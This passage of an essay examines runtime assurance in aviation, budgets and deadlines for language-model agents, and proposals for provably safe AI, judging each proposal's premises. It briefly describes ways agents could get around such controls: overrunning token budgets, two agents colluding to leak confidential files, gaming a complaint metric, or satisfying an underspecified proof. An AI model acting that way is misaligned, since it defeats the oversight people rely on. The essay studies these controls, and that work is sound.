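The designers ranked "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to pilots' acceptance of the system. One pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn it off. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded from the study that the system would not be a nuisance if it acted less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. The system therefore has only 1.5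 seconds in which it can prevent a fatal crash without annoying the pilot.

The rate of false alarms per check also has to be extremely low because the monitor checks so often. If a monitor checks ten times a second and one check in a million gives a false alarm, it will interrupt the pilot about every 28 hours of flight.

### Runtime assurance as an aviation standard

Aviation engineers call this kind of design runtime assurance. The standards body ASTM first published a standard for it, F3269, in 2017. The current edition is *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). ASTM wrote it with drones in mind but thought it might also suit some aircraft with pilots. One of its worked examples is an autopilot based on machine learning.

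The standard calls the unproved component the "complex function" and the fallback the "recovery function". A safety monitor switches to the recovery function when the aircraft reaches a trigger threshold, which developers derive from limits the aircraft must never exceed. Another component checks sensor data before the monitor uses it, because a faulty altimeter could keep the monitor from detecting danger. Developers can upgrade the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) applies the standard's first edition to learned components. A learned component may still behave unexpectedly, but the surrounding design should keep this from affecting safety.

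The strict requirements move from the complex function to the monitor and recovery function that protect the system from it. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain in *ASTM F3269* that if the complex function's job calls for level A assurance, the monitor and recovery function must meet level A. Developers must also check every condition in which the complex function is meant to operate. Where no monitor can detect misbehaviour, or no recovery function can deal with it, they must add one that can or forbid operation under that condition.

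The protection has to be very reliable if nobody knows how good the complex function is. Hobbs and colleagues put the reliability of Auto GCAS at 98%. Suppose a protection system fails in 2% of dangerous situations, and the aircraft may crash at most once in a billion hours. The complex function may then create a dangerous situation at most once in 20 million hours, and by the 3/n rule engineers would need 60 million trouble-free test hours to support that figure. If the protection failed in only one of every 100,000 dangerous situations, one such situation every 10,000 hours would be acceptable, and 30,000 trouble-free test hours could support that. Hobbs and colleagues accept that engineers who use runtime assurance still need some confidence in the main controller.

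They also advise against runtime assurance where a simple controller can do the whole job, because the extra parts cost money, need testing and can fail. Recovery functions can also conflict with each other. If an aircraft is about to hit the ground and enter a no-fly zone, a system that deals with the worst danger first may steer it into the zone to avoid the ground.

### Stopping a program that has not finished

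An unproved program may also take too long. A worst-case execution time bound shows that the program will finish within its time budget. Enforcing the budget, as time partitioning does, only stops the program when the time runs out, whether or not it has finished.

A watchdog timer is a cruder form of enforcement, a counter that restarts the computer unless the program keeps resetting it. Suppose the counter runs for 200 milliseconds and a restart takes 3 seconds. If the program hangs just after resetting the counter, the equipment has no working controller for up to 3.2 seconds, and engineers have to include this in the recovery time. A watchdog also does not detect a program that resets the counter on time but produces wrong results.

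The simulated driving coach built by Prahlad and colleagues shows why a deadline alone is not enough. If the language model misses its deadline, a separate routine can take over and brake the car. The prompt also instructs the model to brake if the car is within 25 metres of the stop sign and moving faster than 2.5 metres per second. Twenty-five metres is enough room to stop. At 10 metres per second, the car travels 5.5 metres during the wait for the next request, a 250-millisecond deadline and a 200-millisecond delay before the brakes act, then another 5.6 metres under emergency braking.

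The deadline routine reacts only to late answers. If the model answers on time but fails to brake, nothing else applies the 25-metre rule. Ordinary code could compare the two numbers in a few microseconds. In a Simplex design, the monitor would make that comparison, and the car would brake when the rule required it, regardless of the model's answer.

### Budgets for language-model agents

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) applies budgets and deadlines to agents built on language models. It begins with a team of four agents, two of which kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days. Nobody had set a limit, and the bill came to $47,000.

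An Agent Contract has seven parts, written

C = (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ).

I and O describe the permitted inputs and the required output. S lists the tools and skills the agent may use. R sets a budget for each resource, such as tokens, web searches or money, and T sets the time limit. Φ contains the conditions for success, and Ψ contains the conditions that end the contract whether or not the agent has succeeded, such as an exhausted budget.

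An agent can hire others by giving them contracts of their own, but their budgets together may not exceed its own:

R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ ≤ R(parent).

If an agent with 100,000 tokens gives 40,000 to each of two helpers, it has 20,000 left for itself and any other helpers. The helpers can divide their shares in the same way. The budgets never add up to more than the original 100,000, however many agents there are.

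Ye and Tan tested contracts in four experiments:

| Task | Limits | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 70 programming problems | 3 rounds of revision and 50,000 tokens | Average use fell from 34,606 tokens to 3,461, and problems solved from 60.0% to 52.9% |
| 50 research topics, three agents each | Shares of 100,000 tokens, and limits on tools | Allocated budgets never exceeded the total |
| 50 logic puzzles | 30, 60 or 90 seconds, with more reasoning at the longer limits | 70%, 76% and 86% solved |
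| 24 crisis messages | A quality target and a limit on rounds | 23% fewer tokens, with similar quality |

The token budget did not cause the 90% saving on the programming problems. Given the average and variance that Ye and Tan report, no run with a contract can have used more than about 30,000 of its 50,000 tokens. The saving must have come from the limit on rounds, which was six without a contract, and from prompts that told the agents how much they had left. The agents with contracts also solved five fewer of the 70 problems. This could be chance, but the sample is too small to rule out a real loss.

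The puzzles show that an agent can stop on time without finishing its task. With the 30-second limit, 13 of the 50 runs timed out and 15 failed. If every timeout counted as a failure, only two runs finished with a wrong answer. Ye and Tan compare an agent under contract to a contract algorithm, but a contract algorithm has an answer ready when its time is up, and an agent may not.

In the research experiment, one agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the system halted it. Ye and Tan explain that the system receives a model call's token count only after the call ends. It can block the next call but cannot interrupt the current one. If it checks after every call, the last call must have used at least 16,000 tokens.

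An agent with a budget of B tokens, whose calls use up to m tokens each, can therefore use almost B + m tokens. Ten helpers could each overrun by one call, even if their budgets added up correctly. A stricter rule would cap each call at m tokens and allow it only if at least m remain. The time limit has the same weakness because the system checks the clock only before each action, so an agent with one second left can start a search that takes a minute.

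### Halfway through a payment

Halting an agent partway through a task may be unsafe. Auto GCAS may not take over during aerial refuelling, when a sudden pull-up could endanger two aircraft. Similarly, suppose a software agent moves $1,000 by taking it out of one account and then adding it to another. If the system halts the agent between the two steps, the money is in neither account.

Databases prevent this by treating both steps as a single transaction, so that either both take effect or neither does. This works only if the same system controls both accounts. If an agent sends a payment order to a bank and stops before the reply arrives, whoever takes over doesn't know whether the bank has paid. Sending the order again could pay the bill twice. Resending is safe if each order has a unique number and the bank ignores duplicates, but someone has to design that fallback in advance.

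Deleting files is harder to guard against because each file is lost immediately. Suppose an agent deletes 1,000 files per second, and the monitor takes up to 130 milliseconds to notice and stop it. By then up to 130 files are gone, and stopping the agent does not bring them back. The monitor would have to check each deletion before it happens, as the checker does with the sorted list. Alternatively, the system could move the files to a holding folder and erase them a week later. The warning time is then a week, long enough for a person to notice the mistake and restore the files.

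The monitor also has to recognise a mistake. Auto GCAS has a terrain map, but nothing comparable shows which files somebody will need next year. A system that cannot tell good actions from bad ones can still limit their number. Sha gives the example of a pump that lets a patient request morphine by pressing a button. The pump can't judge the patient's decisions, and a dose is hard to reverse, but the pump can refuse further doses once the total reaches a safe limit. Similarly, an agent with a $100 spending limit can waste no more than $100, as long as it has no other way to spend money.

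Real-time programmers face a related problem with locks. If a program's budget runs out while it holds a lock, every task that needs the lock has to wait until the program can run again. One solution is to let a program take a lock only if its remaining budget covers the longest time it could hold the lock. An agent could follow the same rule and start a payment only if it has enough time left to complete or cancel it. To apply that rule, the developers would need an upper bound on how long the bank can take to reply.

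## The case for applying the precedent to AI agents, premise by premise

Runtime assurance allows for a component that may be wrong and limits the harm it can do. Some researchers want to go further and let an AI agent act only with a mathematical guarantee that its actions are safe enough. They often cite older branches of engineering. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out that aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices must pass strict certification, and argue that equally dangerous AI systems should meet standards at least as strict. They also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, before better theory cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

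### What the proposals would build

Dalrymple and colleagues' design has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or puts an upper bound on the probability that it does not. In a timing guarantee, the processor model, the deadline and the analysis tools play similar roles.

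Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, want computers that run a program only with a machine-checkable proof that it satisfies the computer's rules. They compare this to drug approval, where a company has to show a regulator that a drug is safe before selling it.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to test such ideas with a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, hoped in ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) for the kind of assurance people expect from "nuclear power and passenger aviation". A "gatekeeper" AI would check what other agents did in jobs such as balancing an electricity grid.

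The programme has since changed course. In *Safeguarded AI*, a May 2026 statement of the programme's aims, its current director, Ammann, considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. ARIA moved £18 million from training specialised AI to tools for writing and checking proofs. According to its *Safeguarded AI* web page, ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and is now funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. Ammann lists real-time scheduling with worst-case execution time bounds among possible later applications.

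The comparison with aviation depends on five premises. Developers must be able to state the requirement exactly before deployment, restrict the program to a form that they can analyse and that is still useful, and model the machine and its surroundings accurately enough. They must also be able to combine guarantees about the parts into one about the whole, and keep the system unchanged once it is certified.

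### Stating the requirement

An engineer can check whether a task finishes within 10 milliseconds by timing it from release to completion, but "does no serious harm" is much harder to define.

| | "Finishes within 10 ms" | "Does no serious harm" |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a violation | Completion more than 10 ms after release | People disagree about borderline cases |
| When an observer can tell | After 10 ms | Perhaps years later |
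| What the model must cover | The program, the processor and other tasks | Everyone and everything the agent might affect |
| What to compare it with | Nothing else | What would have happened otherwise |

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is vague. Developers could instead forbid an agent to give advice it believes is harmful, but they would need a reliable way to read its beliefs. They could also use a measurable substitute, such as the number of complaints, but an agent could reduce complaints by making it harder to complain.

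Ammann suggests comparing the agent with doing nothing. One way to write such a rule is

P(harm if the agent acts) − P(harm if it does nothing) ≤ ε.

Suppose a power grid has a 30% chance of a blackout if the agent does nothing. A plan that reduces the chance to 25% would satisfy the rule even if another plan would reduce it to 1%. Developers would also have to choose ε and decide how far into the future to count harm.

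The premise is much more plausible for narrow requirements. Dalrymple and colleagues' examples include a computer that no one can log into without the right credentials and a DNA synthesiser that cannot make certain pathogens. They add that a requirement may be easier to state for a whole system than for one part. For example, engineers can require a car not to hit pedestrians even though nobody can define exactly which camera images contain a pedestrian.

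Such requirements leave out much of the harm a general-purpose agent could do. A commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a 2024 essay by Andrew Dickson, describes a program that sends a series of ordinary requests to a remote database server and triggers an unknown bug. The developer can specify what the program should do, but to rule out damage to other systems, the specification would have to cover the weaknesses of every system the program might reach, including those nobody has discovered.

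Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what the system should do. That is true, but people testing an agent can judge each result as they see it, whereas a proof needs a definition that covers every case in advance.

A 10-millisecond deadline is a limit that engineers derive from a particular harm, as with the airbag, rather than a definition of safety. Developers can sometimes do the same for an agent, for example by setting a spending limit to prevent large financial losses. But no similar calculation gives a set of limits that would prevent every serious harm by an agent that can write to anyone and run any program. The first premise therefore holds for particular harms that developers can name, but not for serious harm in general.

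### Restricting the program

Real-time programmers limit their loops and still write useful software. Tegmark and Omohundro propose a much bigger restriction, since they expect powerful deployed systems will generally not be neural networks. They argue that the great strength of neural networks is learning, and that ordinary code could carry out the learned method just as efficiently. One AI would learn the method, and another could extract it and write it as code with a proof.

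In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a neural network that learned to add numbers. An automated tool converted it into a Python program, and the researchers proved that the program adds any numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. Tegmark calls this a toy example. Addition has a short, exact definition, unlike most of what a language model learns. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that language models look "far too messy" for easy verification. They also accept that an AI might already have to be as capable as a human to turn all its own knowledge into code.

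Some critics doubt that a useful general-purpose AI could take this form. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who suspected that such proofs might be possible only for a fictitious AI that needed infeasible computing power. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software tools but argues that using them in place of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive. ARIA's experience supports this concern. ARIA had hoped to show a safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat service. Its hypothesis was that high-risk AI might not become openly available, but it concluded that AI progress had disproved this.

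The best reply is that developers can leave the agent unrestricted and verify its output. In Dalrymple and colleagues' design, the AI can be a neural network that nobody understands, as long as its output passes the verifier. For example, a language model could translate a program from C to Rust, and the verifier could check that both versions do the same thing. Sha similarly uses a simple checker to catch a sorting program's mistakes.

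This works when the output has an exact test of correctness, as many programs, chip designs and timetables do, but not for negotiations or personal advice. One commenter on Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked what fraction of economically valuable work could pass such a check. The smaller that fraction, the more useful work developers would have to give up.

### Modelling the machine and its surroundings

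Engineers already find it hard to check a processor model. A guarantee against harm would also need a model of everything the agent's actions might affect.

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) illustrates the difference with the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers used a formal verification tool to check its software for internal faults, but this could not show that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and the paper cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk to software. If proofs eliminated every software failure, about 40% of missions would still fail.

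Dickson also argues that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating the human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A commenter called this argument unfair because the proposals involve narrower checks, such as whether a DNA synthesiser is making a particular pathogen. But a list of known pathogens would not cover a new one. Dalrymple and colleagues also want an AI that can bound the risk from any given DNA sequence, and Dickson's objection applies to that more ambitious goal.

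Dickson further says that most supporters want to guarantee a failure rate of zero. Agustín Martínez Suñé, who now works on ARIA's programme, replied that the approach allows for some probability of harm. The guarantee can also allow for an imperfect world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a proof that covers n steps should hold in the real world with probability at least

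(1 − ε)ⁿ.

Suppose an agent acts once a second and ε is one in a million. The probability is then at least 99.6% over an hour, 92% over a day and 7% over 30 days. A probability of 99.9% over a year would require an ε of about one in 30 billion. Testing would have to run for about 3,000 years without an error to support that figure under the 3/n rule.

People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model could list a range of things each person might do, and that the verifier could check that the agent is safe in every case. But the verifier cannot prove anything useful if the range is too wide, as is also true of the ranges of values that timing tools track. If the recipient of an email might do anything a person can do, the verifier would have to reject every email. To narrow the range, developers would need evidence that people will not behave in certain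 ways, even after a persuasive agent has talked to them.

Another commenter on Ammann's reply called claims that such models are feasible "risible", and said that monitoring the system during operation would be pointless if the guarantee were real. The second point goes too far, because every engineering guarantee depends on assumptions, and it makes sense to watch for signs that one has failed, as runtime assurance does when it checks sensor data.

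Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But to do harm, an AI needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, while a guarantee has to cover everything the AI might do. People might also be unable to inspect the AI's own world model.

Omohundro replied to Dickson that physicists already have a complete theory of everything in ordinary experience, and that each engineering discipline has formal models of its field. Another participant answered that no one could predict in detail how water freezes from the basic theory without experiments on water. Even with perfect laws, a model needs data about the starting state. Dickson cites a map of about one-millionth of a human brain that took up 1.4 petabytes, so a whole brain at that level of detail would need about 1.4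 million petabytes.

A model can also predict well on average and still be dangerous. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety. Suppose a model correctly predicts the results of 999 plans out of 1,000 but rates the last one, which is disastrous, as the best. An agent that always picks the highest-rated plan will choose the disastrous one every time.

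The third premise is therefore strongest for closed systems with few kinds of input, such as a firewall, and weakest for agents that deal with people. Some people who fear advanced AI reject the demand for proof altogether. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, from If Anyone Builds It, says that a proof of good behaviour is probably impossible even in principle, because we might be wrong about how the world works.

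### Combining guarantees about the parts

Tegmark and Omohundro expect developers to divide large programs into small functions, each with its own proof. This makes proofs easier to find. If the number of possible proofs doubles with each extra symbol, a 40-symbol proof has about a trillion candidates, while two independent 20-symbol proofs have only about 2 million in total.

HACMS, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, provided practical evidence that verified parts can protect a larger system. Vehicles with verified components such as the seL4 microkernel withstood sustained attacks by expert testers. One of the vehicles was a helicopter with people on board.

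Guarantees about AI agents are harder to combine than guarantees about timing, because a property of each agent may not be a property of the group. Suppose one agent can read a company's confidential files but has no internet access, and another can use the internet but cannot read the files. Neither can leak a file alone, but they can do it together if the first can send messages to the second. Developers could forbid the first agent to pass on confidential information, but they would then have to define which sentences reveal it. Timing analysis can avoid this difficulty because each task's demand on the processor is a number, and engineers can add these numbers together.

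Many learned components have no formal specification. Dalrymple and colleagues describe methods that derive what each part must do from the requirement for the whole system. For example, a car may be safe as long as its camera system detects every obstacle within 30 metres at least once in any ten images. This gives developers a precise requirement, but tests may be their only evidence that the camera system meets it.

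Proofs about software can fail because of flaws in the layers beneath it. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for cybersecurity proposals, warns that a compiler can turn correct source code into a vulnerable program, and that the chip may also have weaknesses. Omohundro agrees that a weakness at one level can spread to others. ARIA's answer is to extend the proofs down through the compiler to the chip. This is reasonable for software and hardware, whose designs engineers can describe exactly, but it does not help with an agent's effects on people.

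### Keeping the certified system fixed

Aviation authorities approve one version of a program on particular hardware. AI developers often update their models, and an agent's tools can change without the developer's knowledge. Suppose an agent uses an email service that saves each message as a draft for a person to approve. If the service starts sending messages immediately, the agent becomes more dangerous even though its own code hasn't changed. If an agent has 20 tools and each changes once every 100 days on average, one of them will change about every five days.

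The surroundings change too. Dalrymple and colleagues say developers should assume that powerful AI will itself create new situations. For example, once people are used to autonomous cars, they may drive more aggressively around them, which would make earlier safety figures unreliable.

Dickson also objects that someone who uses a chatbot over the internet cannot tell whether it is the system the proof describes. Tegmark and Omohundro's hardware would partly address this by requiring every new program to come with its own proof. Users would still need a reason to trust the remote hardware, and the proof might assume that the email service works as it did before.

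Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving an agent for a limited time, after which it must pass verification again or move to a safe mode. A shorter period is easier to verify, but renewal alone does not reduce the risk. In the example with one action a second, 30 daily approvals at 92% each still give only 7% over the month, unless the developers find and correct errors in the model at each renewal.

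*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that keep improving their world models and use formal analysis to detect and correct departures from the specification. This would make verification part of learning. But Yu warns that errors can persist through updates, so developers would also have to show that the correction process works.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that verification takes less work with repetition, because developers can reuse the specification and the tools for each new system. This is an advantage over tests that have to be redone from scratch each time. But a new model may have abilities that the old specification does not cover.

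A stronger answer is to make the guarantee independent of the model, as the Simplex architecture does. A spending limit enforced by the bank still works after the developers replace the agent's language model, but it protects only against overspending.

### What cheaper proofs can and cannot do

Formal verification has remained rare because it takes so much work. ARIA reports that verifying the 9,300 lines of seL4 took about 27 person-years, or fewer than two lines per person per working day. CompCert, a verified compiler, took six person-years and about 100,000 lines of proof.

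This work now takes much less effort because of AI, and AI systems write machine-checked proofs at large scale. ARIA cites a 2025 test with 12,504 formal specifications in three programming languages. General-purpose language models, given only the specification, produced a program with a valid proof for 82% of the specifications in Dafny, 44% in Verus/Rust and 27% in Lean. Models have improved considerably since then.

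People do not have to trust the AI that writes the proof, because a small program can check each step. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a checker with 300 lines of code. They would let AI write both the program and the proof, but not the checker. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple adds that a proof checker is much harder for an AI system to cheat than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case.

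The models in the 2025 test received the specifications ready-made. This matters because a specification can leave out something the developer wanted. Suppose a developer asks for a sorting program and specifies only that no item in the output may be smaller than the one before it. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and an AI could prove that it does. The checker would accept the proof because it has no information about what the developer wanted. The specification should also have required the output to contain exactly the same items as the input.

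AI can help people find such gaps. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that it could propose specifications, criticise them and generate cases in which two versions give different results. A developer who saw the list 3, 1, 2 turn into an empty list would notice the mistake at once. When a specification concerns harm, the right answer may be much less obvious, and someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable and who should bear it. Tegmark and Omohundro want humans to keep control of this step. Ammann says that as proofs become easier to produce, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions".

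ARIA therefore asked for independent experts to attack the components its teams verify. Each eight-week cycle has six weeks for building and proof, one for attacks and one for review. The attackers look for gaps in the specification, kinds of attack the developers left out, and faults in the hardware or software that the proof assumes works correctly.

Dickson predicted in 2024 that AI would help more with finding proofs than with modelling the world or writing specifications. He thought major help against the most serious threats would come only with superintelligence, if at all. Proof methods have improved quickly since, and the projects ARIA now funds apply them to software and hardware, where exact specifications are easiest to write. These projects include work on containing AI agents and on protecting code used in millions of Android devices.
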